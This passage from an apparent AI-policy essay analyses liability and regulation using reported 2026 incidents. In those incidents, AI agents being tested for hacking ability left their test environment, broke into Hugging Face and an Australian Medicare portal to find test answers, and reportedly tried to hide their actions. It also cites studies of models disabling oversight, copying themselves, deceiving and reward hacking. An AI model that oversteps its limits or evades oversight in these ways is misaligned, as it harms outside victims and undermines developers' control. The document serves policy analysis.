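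They disagree most about the American nuclear industry, where plant owners buy insurance but owe nothing above a legal limit. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that AI law might follow this model. Weil objected that society can reasonably accept the remaining risk from nuclear plants because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody has comparable knowledge about advanced AI. He wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the largest risks themselves.

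Shavell's conditions favour Weil's case for harms a company can afford to compensate, and his opponents' case for larger harms. Narayanan and Kapoor would put neither approach first. They prefer defences that work without a court, because they worry that victims will struggle to prove what caused their loss and that fear of lawsuits will discourage useful development.

The table compares all these policies. The last column covers people who run a developer or a government and use its AI to seize power.

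| Policy | Criminals and terrorists | Rival states | Misaligned AI | Leaders seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and monitoring | Useful if the model stays on the developer's servers | Little use if the state has its own model | Checks are useless; monitoring helps | Useless if the leaders control the checks |
| Security for weights | Useful until similar models spread | Useful, but a determined state may succeed | Useful against escape | Little use |
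| Limits on open weights | Buy time | Little use; may weaken defenders | Prevent irreversible releases but hinder research | Harmful |
| Public defences | Useful if work starts early | Useful | Useful against today's agents; doubtful against far more capable AI | Independent courts and a free press help |
| Tests before release | Useful | Little use | Too late for internal harm; unreliable if the model detects them | Little use without independent testers |
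| Rules for internal use | Help only against theft | Help only against theft | Very useful | Useful if outsiders enforce them |
| Licences, training limits or a pause | Weaken as costs fall | Harmful if only one side complies | Potentially the strongest, if they bind everyone | May be harmful by concentrating control |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Some use | Useful if it covers near misses | Useful if whistleblowers have protection |
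| International agreements on training | Little use | Useful if states can verify them | Useful if states can verify them | Little use |
| Liability | Useful for compensable harm | Little use | Useful for compensable harm | Useless if courts lose their independence |

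## Testing the method on the 2026 hacks by AI agents

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good case for testing the steps so far, because both companies published accounts of it and the officials who responded had very different threats in mind.

### The break-in and how it came to light

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous system of AI agents, which took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, such as access keys. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its publicly available models. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

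Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents left their closed test environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. They also got into four accounts on other online services.

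In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July and adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. The next day the two companies compared findings and discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, about 700 of which took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

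Other developers soon reported similar hacks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations during testing. Meta said a misconfigured test had let a model onto the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. Because these hacks happened during tests, a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late to prevent them.

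In June, an OpenAI agent also broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, after staff asked it to research public spending on medicine. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency's mailbox for public tip-offs, and the agency read the email the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, three months after the agent got in.

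### Running the test

On 16 July, a careful observer would have recorded the cause of the Hugging Face attack as unclear. Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an open-weight model that had none. Both possibilities suggest a human criminal, so a legislator drafting a bill that week would probably have aimed it at misuse.

By 21 July the facts were much clearer. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but only inside a closed test, and no human wanted them to attack Hugging Face. The models ran on OpenAI's own systems, the harm was modest, and the courts were working normally. The incident therefore counts as a misaligned act whose harm can be compensated, so liability can apply.

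A negligence claim would depend most on whether OpenAI could have prevented the hacks. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in May that an agent had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, after agents had taken over an internal service and it had stopped working, OpenAI took the service offline and closed some of the gaps. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also found that a review system from its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

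So a victim could name several precautions that OpenAI might have taken. Weil worried that victims of misaligned AI often couldn't do this, because nobody knows how to make such systems safe. In this case the missing precautions were mostly ordinary ones, such as stopping a test after an alarm. OpenAI's best defense might be that its competitors' tests had failed too, though a jury could decide that all the companies were careless.

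The questions about deterrence have less comfortable answers, especially for the Medicare breach:

| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Could the victim notice the harm and trace it? | It noticed within days and traced the agents with OpenAI's help | It noticed nothing until OpenAI's email |
| Could the victim sue? | Yes | Probably, but the defendant is abroad |
| Would a court function? | Yes | Yes |
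| Could the defendant pay? | Yes | Yes |
| Would judgment come soon enough? | Probably not before OpenAI had replaced these models | Probably not |
| Did the developer believe in the risk? | It was testing for hacking ability, but let the tests go on after warnings | It had given the agent fewer safeguards than its public models have |

OpenAI reacted quickly, stopping all training of the research model on 25 July, two months before anyone sued it over the break-in. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but so may embarrassment, political pressure and alarm at what the model had done. The case therefore doesn't show how much liability deters on its own.

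### Why liability had little grip

#### Intent

The federal hacking law requires intent, and nothing suggests that the companies told their agents to enter anyone else's network. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that even if an agent can intend something, it will be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

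A negligence claim doesn't depend on intent, but it does need a victim who thinks the loss is worth a lawsuit.

#### Small losses

The federal hacking law lets victims sue for damages if they lost at least $5,000, according to Dickinson Wright. Hugging Face probably spent far more than that on investigators and repairs, but someone whose account the agents only read may have no losses that a court would count.

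Hugging Face also had reasons not to sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". OpenAI also gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. In November, Dickinson Wright described two lawsuits against OpenAI over its agents' conduct, neither of them from Hugging Face.

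Even a successful claim might not have changed OpenAI's decisions much. Suppose, with invented figures, that the break-in cost Hugging Face $3 million and that a claim had a 60% chance of success. OpenAI would expect to pay $1.8 million. If stopping the tests in June would have cost $10 million in lost research time, carrying on would have been cheaper, even if managers had known a break-in was certain.

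Punitive damages could make up the difference if a court treated the break-in as a near miss. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the recent incidents "warning shots" at the Senate hearing that Liu covered. But if courts capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation, they could add at most $27 million here.

#### Disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help. The Australian government had not detected the Medicare breach, and learned of it only because OpenAI searched the records of billions of test and training runs and chose to report what it found. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the chance of a successful lawsuit would have been close to zero.

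OpenAI also decided how long to wait. It said it needed the time between August and September for "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", as Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains. A delay can protect victims when publicity would help other hackers exploit the same flaw, but it doesn't justify withholding information from the victim, who has to repair the flaw.

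A law requiring developers to notify victims within, say, three days would help against both misuse and misalignment, since victims need the same information in either case. Somebody would also have to read the notices. The Australian agency checked its mailbox once a day and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw was real.

### The threats officials had in mind

At the start of the summer, the US government was thinking about misuse. A June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize cases against "bad actors" who use AI agents for nefarious purposes, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). That made sense for extortionists who use an agent to hack, but no such person was directing OpenAI's agents.

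Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, kept to the same threat model after the break-in. When Senator Josh Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing, Patel said the bureau should go after people who had created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the bureau couldn't punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took, changed and spread, the Los Angeles Times reports. His answer is sensible for an open-weight model that a criminal has altered, but nobody had taken or changed OpenAI's model, which was running inside the company that built it.

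Patel's position is easier to defend as a view of criminal law, which usually requires a guilty mind, and the FBI has limited staff. But it would be a mistake to treat it as the government's whole answer. If investigators look only for criminals, they will find nobody to investigate after a misaligned act, and nobody will examine the developer's carelessness unless a civil court or a regulator does.

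Safeguards against misuse also hindered Hugging Face's investigators. They first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because the safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own machines. The company says this is not an argument against safeguards, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. A government that restricted open-weight models to stop criminals would have to give investigators another way to analyse attacks.

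Hawley instead called agents "a product" at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that he chaired on 30 September. He said a company that makes one recklessly should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). His principle was "if you break it, you pay for it". On this view it doesn't matter much whether anyone meant the harm, so it fits the Hugging Face case far better than Patel's view does.

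Hawley also declined to say whether AI threatens humanity's survival. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he objected to companies that warn of "the end of the world" but won't accept any blame, and he preferred to discuss how to hold them accountable. This makes it easier for people who disagree about the size of the danger to support his approach. But his examples are all harms after which somebody could still sue, so they don't cover a disaster that leaves nobody able to.

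Other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about China. Joni Ernst argued that it wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. They disagreed about how much safety rules would hurt the United States, and neither argument helps decide who should pay Hugging Face.

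Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, came closest to matching the remedy to the threat. He told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer-protection law might already apply, but that criminal statutes written for human hackers depend on intent. Liu reports that Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. This would remove the need to prove intent for the worst harms that courts can still handle. It probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face hack, where nobody was hurt and the damage was to a company's computers.

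The White House preferred to rely on a promise from AI executives. The day before the hearing, it announced that they had signed what President Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that the companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

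On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would fill part of the gap in the hacking law. According to MeriTalk, it would create separate duties for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them.

An operator would be liable under the federal hacking law if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking. Prosecutors would have to show that the operator knew it was running the agent, but apparently not that it wanted the agent to hack anyone. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

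The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. They could sue even if the victim didn't think a lawsuit was worthwhile. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

OpenAI was both operator and developer in the Hugging Face case. It had reason to know that its models could hack, because it was measuring their ability to do so. In court, the two sides would argue about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the alarms of May and June would probably be the main evidence.

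The bill is less clear about who has to be reckless. In MeriTalk's summary, the agent "recklessly causes" damage, so a court would have to judge software as if it had a state of mind. In Hawley's own description, the user who deploys the agent has to be reckless. Courts could apply that version much more easily, and a final text should adopt it.

"Reason to know" is a low standard for a crime that could send someone to prison, since it covers people who should have known something but didn't. But it has a large advantage for dealing with misalignment, because a developer can't escape liability by refusing to test its models. Thorough tests would still give prosecutors better evidence, though.

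The duties on operators matter more once customers run the agents. Dickinson Wright notes that one of the biggest developers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" by contract for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can determine which of the two companies pays, but they wouldn't stop a victim like Hugging Face, which never signed them, from suing the developer. The bill likewise gives the developer and the customer separate duties.

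The bill covers both misuse and misalignment, but only when they involve hacking. It would not apply to an agent that helps make a pathogen, or one that swindles people without breaking into a computer. Congress had not passed it by 9 November.

### The LASST lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, tried existing law instead. On 29 September it sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco Superior Court under California's computer-crime statute and unfair competition law. LASST wants the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission, and to order changes to development practices that LASST considers unsafe. It doesn't ask for damages.

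An order of this kind, called an *injunction*, suits a case where the losses are small and the danger is another incident. A company that violates an injunction can face further penalties from the court, however little the victim lost. But a ban on unauthorised access would add little by itself, because OpenAI already didn't want its agents to break in and failed to notice when they did. The changes to how OpenAI tests and monitors its models would do more, if the court were willing to specify them.

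The suit is weak on whether OpenAI knew what its agents were doing. California's statute applies to someone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission or causes someone else to do so. LASST relies on the state's new ban on blaming an AI's autonomy (AB 316), according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), but that ban doesn't prove OpenAI's knowledge. The warnings in May and June might help LASST prove it, though knowing that agents have reached the internet is different from knowing that they are inside Hugging Face.

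The other difficulty is that the agents never hacked LASST. It says it suffered harm because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident (The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). A court may find that harm too indirect. LASST may also need the same argument to invoke the ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, which applies only where the AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Hugging Face would have had a much simpler case because the agents hacked it directly.

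OpenAI calls the breach a serious incident but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit", and it was still fighting the suit in early November. It points to its technical report and to its decisions to slow development and to hold back a model for not meeting its safety standards.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked for a much broader order in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, he wants to bar the company from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party. He relies on consumer-protection law, so he doesn't have to show that an agent hacked the state of Florida. If he wins, the court will have imposed something close to a licensing requirement on OpenAI but not on Anthropic, Meta or Google, whose agents also broke into other organisations.

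## How to state the assumptions behind a policy and test them

Officials at the hearings on the 2026 hacks said which threat worried them, but legislators rarely do so in the text of a bill. A reader can still work out most of the assumptions behind a bill from the harms it lists, how large a harm has to be to count, who must comply, when the bill applies and who enforces it.

### Five American texts

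- SB 53, a California law, makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- SB 3444, an Illinois bill, would shield developers from liability for "critical harms". OpenAI backed it, as Tomolia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reported in April. The bill went back to the assignments committee on 22 May and has not passed (BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) lists its history). Illinois instead enacted a law that requires yearly outside audits, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, according to the Daily Herald.
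- Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court block dangerous models. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. Critics called it too weak, and the company promised to rewrite part of it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the ability to shut their models down, and would let the government order them to do so. Two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)).
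- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar puts it in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

None of the three federal proposals has become law. AI legislation in the United States was largely stalled at the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

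| | Harms | Size that counts | Who is covered | When it applies | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Help with weapons of mass destruction; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; escape from control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | At release, during internal use and after incidents | California's attorney general; employees, over whistleblower protections |
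| SB 3444 | Weapons of mass destruction; crimes by models acting without human intervention | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property damage | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations or $100 million of computing | When victims sue | Courts, by dismissing claims |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, escape from control | As in SB 53, but the risk must also be imminent | The largest developers | Before release or during use | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge |
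| AI Kill Switch Act | Catastrophic harm from a deployed model | "Catastrophic" | Developers earning at least $500 million a year | When a model becomes dangerous | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The existence of superintelligent AI | None | Anyone developing it | Before such AI exists | Federal government |

### What the details reveal

The harms a policy lists show whose behaviour its drafters worried about. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the full text of the California law, names three things a model might do. Giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is misuse, and escaping the control of its developer or user is mostly misalignment. A cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision can be either.

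A criminal might direct a model step by step in an attack on a power grid. The law's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves this attack out, even if it does $5 billion of damage, because a human supervises it, it uses no such weapon, and the model obeys its user. The same attack by an unsupervised agent would count. None of the three lists mentions people who run a company or a government and use its AI to seize power.

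SB 53 also counts only harm from a single incident, which reflects a focus on sudden disasters. If an AI system tricked a million people out of $2,000 each in separate scams, they would lose $2 billion in total, but no single scam would come near the threshold.

The Illinois threshold could let a careless developer owe less for a larger harm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it until release and published a report on its tests would be liable for a critical harm only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness. If a careless developer met these conditions and its agent, acting alone, committed a crime that destroyed $900 million of property, the victims could sue for all of it, but if the crime destroyed $1.1 billion of property, they couldn't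 sue for any of it.

Developers would lose the incentive to be careful just as the harm became more serious. The Future of Life Institute's model bill uses the same $1 billion threshold but makes developers strictly liable above it. A supporter of the Illinois bill could argue that the threat of a lawsuit deters little when the damages exceed what a company owns. This argument applies to a $2 trillion pandemic, but several developers could pay $1.1 billion in damages many times over.

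The size thresholds for companies rest on the assumption that making a dangerous model takes a great deal of money, which Toner's argument about falling costs makes doubtful for misuse. A criminal who downloads a model and retrains it on a few machines has no duties under SB 53. The law's preamble states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), on which it based the draft bill, proposed a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but would cover only companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

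The stage at which a rule starts to apply to a model reveals a lot about the drafters' view of misalignment. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and to send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. The Illinois bill requires only documents at release. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for their bill, yet they describe the bill's target as a *deployed* model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. If the Kill Switch Act used that definition, it might not cover agents that escape from an internal test, especially if they run on a prototype that the company never meant to release.

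SB 53's reporting rules have a similar gap. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Even if nobody is harmed, a developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it under SB 53 would probably depend on whether the agents' attempts to hide their actions met that description. Anthropic's framework would make every theft of a covered model's weights reportable.

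A law's enforcement rules show how much its drafters trust companies and officials. Only California's attorney general can seek the fines in SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face the fine, and the law sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to report an incident. Employees who assess or manage AI risks can also sue, but only over the law's whistleblower protections. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law because enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. However, victims keep their existing right to sue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that state bills became law when they were modest and matched what companies already did, while the strictest ones failed.

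Anthropic's draft would give the government more power than SB 53 does, but with many restraints. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a model, and the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. A critic quoted by Hashim points out that the draft doesn't require the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the draft would override some state laws. The evaluators could certify themselves, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

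Such a text evidently reflects a fear of government overreach as well as of dangerous AI. Anthropic has reason to fear overreach, since the US government forced it to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks in June. But the requirement that a risk be *imminent* is much better suited to a terrorist plot that investigators have uncovered than to a misaligned model. If a model behaves well until it has a chance to escape, nobody can show a judge beforehand that it will soon do harm.

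Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline on 30 November that better fits the assumption that misalignment is the main threat. According to Common Dreams, it includes risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before making their models more capable. These rules would apply even if no disaster seemed near. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

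Sanders and Casar give that argument less weight than the risk that nobody could control the result. Their bill aims to keep the dangerous system from existing, so it depends less than the others on what happens after a harm and more on how it defines that system. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. A list of traits that is too broad will cover ordinary products, while one that is too narrow may let a developer build the dangerous system before an inspector notices.

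### A form for a proposal's author

Readers would have less detective work to do if authors answered these questions when they published a proposal:

1. What is the main threat?
2. What is the evidence for it?
3. What must still work for the policy to be enforceable? Consider the courts, the defendant's ability to pay, detection and time.
4. What does the policy do if the other threat is the real one?
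5. What would change the author's mind?

A useful answer to the last question names something people could observe, preferably by a certain date, rather than just "new evidence". For example, "If no developer has traced a serious break-in to its own agents by the end of 2028, I would drop the monitoring rule" is a useful answer, even if others would choose a different date.

The AI Kill Switch Act makes a good example because its sponsors have explained what they want to prevent. They might fill in the form like this:

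| Question | Answer for the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|
| Main threat | A model that its developer still runs starts to do catastrophic harm, because it is misaligned or because its safeguards against misuse are too weak. |
| Evidence | OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. In controlled tests, some models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves to other servers. No incident so far has been catastrophic. |
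| What must still work | *Courts:* needed to collect fines, but not to press the switch. *Ability to pay:* needed only for fines. *Detection:* essential. *Time:* the order must arrive before the system copies itself elsewhere or finishes the attack. |
| If the other threat is real | Against criminals who use the developer's servers, a shutdown works but cuts off every honest customer. Against criminals or states with their own copy, it does nothing. Officials who wanted to seize power could use it against companies that opposed them. |
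| What would change the author's mind | A drill in which a large developer could not find and stop all running copies of its model within an hour, or a run of serious incidents involving copies outside developers' control. |

The third row shows the bill's main weakness. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, so a switch would have stopped the agents earlier only if somebody had noticed them earlier. The bill would require developers to report incidents and preserve records, but developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Requiring them to monitor internal agents would probably make the switch much more useful.

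The fourth row matters because the bill relies on one official's judgment. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports fines of up to $20 million a day for a developer that defies an emergency order. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the Trump administration would decide when to issue such orders. Someone who fears runaway AI may accept that arrangement, but someone who fears an AI-enabled coup would want a judge to review each order within days.

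### What the evidence can say about likelihood

An author who has named a main threat must also say how much weight it deserves. For misuse, Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of fraud and other crimes, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. They also report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. Much of this evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses, so it leaves out attackers the companies didn't notice and probably most who run open models on their own machines.

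No publicly recorded incident has reached the thresholds in SB 53 or Anthropic's draft. The law firm Baker Botts looked at the incidents that leading developers had disclosed and found no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* makes the same point about cases that include AI-assisted espionage, models that escaped from tests and coding agents that ran destructive commands on companies' live data. Past incidents can therefore help to estimate compensable harm from both misuse and misalignment, but they provide little direct evidence about harm that can't be compensated.

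*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the best attempt to grade the evidence for loss of control. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three of its authors rated each study separately, asking whether it measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated a study "speculative" if it failed on any of these. If they mostly had cautions about it, they rated it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what it had found.

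Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible:

- strategic deception,
- reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success,
- agency,
- learning the wrong goal,
- persuasion, and
- self-preservation.

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control weakly plausible overall. They considered the evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves speculative, because the only two studies disagreed. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible" because the evidence leaned against it.

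A policy designer can't convert that phrase into a percentage, because it describes the strength of the evidence, and evidence for a large risk can be weak. The studies covered only systems available up to mid-2025, and none scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. A high score may be impossible for the most dangerous properties, since a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would require letting it escape. The 2026 hacks were somewhat more realistic because they took place on other companies' computers, although OpenAI had told its agents to hack within the test.

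Uuk and colleagues' finding on situational awareness seems to conflict with Bengio and colleagues, who report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This may be partly because a model can recognise a test without knowing much about itself. Uuk and colleagues also say this finding depended more than any other on how strictly they scored the studies. The disagreement matters for any policy that relies on testing.

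Experts still disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement, so an author should use a range.

Counting incidents would unfairly favour misuse as the main threat, because fraud leaves thousands of small cases, whereas a takeover might come without warning and leave no records. Uuk and colleagues therefore want regulators to adjust the evidence they demand to the kind of risk. Their argument is sound, but it could excuse almost any fear if authors didn't have to state what would count against it, so the form includes a question about this. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for certainty.

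### A sensitivity test

A sensitivity test shows whether a disagreement about likelihood changes the choice of policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that society expects 100 units of harm from AI next year and an official has to choose between two policy packages.

- Package A is liability with compulsory insurance. It prevents 60% of compensable harm but only 5% of harm that is not compensable.
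- Package B is government approval before release. It prevents 30% of compensable harm and 40% of the rest.

If q is the share of the expected harm that is not compensable, A prevents 60(1 − q) + 5q units and B prevents 30(1 − q) + 40q. The two are equal when q is 30/65, or about 46%. A is better when q is below that share, and B is better when q is above it.

The official might also consider expanding package A to include punitive damages for near misses. If that let A prevent 20% of non-compensable harm instead of 5%, the crossover would move to 60%.

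| Share of expected harm that is not compensable | A prevents | A with near-miss damages prevents | B prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49 | 52 | 32 |
| 46% | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| 60% | 27 | 36 | 36 |
| 70% | 21.5 | 32 | 37 |

An official who thinks the share is 20% and a colleague who thinks it is 40% can stop arguing, because both should choose A. If their estimates are 40% and 55%, the disagreement matters, but both should choose A if near-miss damages are available. Whether American courts would allow such damages then matters more than the odds of a takeover.

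The prevention figures deserve the same treatment. For any two packages of this kind, the crossover is

**A's lead on compensable harm ÷ (A's lead on compensable harm + B's lead on the rest)**

which for the original figures is 30 ÷ (30 + 35). Suppose models learn to recognise the government's tests, so that B prevents only 20% of non-compensable harm. B's lead on that harm shrinks from 35 points to 15, and the crossover rises to 67%. Now suppose instead that victims trace fewer harms to the right model, so that A prevents only 45% of compensable harm. Its lead falls to 15 points, and the crossover drops to 30%.

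Changing two figures together can have a larger effect. If courts allowed near-miss damages and models also recognised the tests, A and B would each prevent 20% of non-compensable harm. B would then have no advantage, even for someone who thought almost all the danger came from a takeover. So people can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about liability, which limits Erdil's claim that such disputes are really about how much harm AI could do.

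### How the test can mislead

The quantity q is a share of expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by damage, but people often use the share of incidents instead. Suppose AI causes 1,000 compensable incidents a year that cost $10 million each, or $10 billion in total, and there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. Almost every incident is compensable, but the catastrophe also adds $10 billion of expected harm, so q is 50% and package B is the better choice.

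If the chance of the catastrophe were 1 in 2,000, q would be 33% and A would be the better policy. A becomes better than B once the chance falls below about 1 in 1,170, and no survey or experiment can measure such a probability that finely. An official who reports that q is 47%, and that B is therefore the right policy, is claiming more precision than the evidence allows. It would be more honest to report that B is better if the chance is well above 1 in 1,000, that A is better if it is well below, and that the estimates fall on both sides.

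Valued at $10 million a life, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so even a 1 in 10 million chance adds $8 billion of expected harm and brings q to 44%, almost enough to favour B. Someone who dismisses the chance as tiny may not have multiplied it by the size of the loss. It is just as easy to look only at the stakes. Refusing to discuss probabilities because extinction is too terrible in effect sets q close to 100%.

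Comparing two packages can also make it easy to overlook the option of adopting both. If A and B worked independently, B would prevent 30% of the compensable harm that A left behind. Together they would prevent 72% of all compensable harm and 43% of non-compensable harm. At the original crossover, where each package alone prevents about 35 units, both together would prevent about 59. Even if they overlapped as much as possible, they would prevent about 51, so adding the second package would be worthwhile if it cost society less than 16 units.

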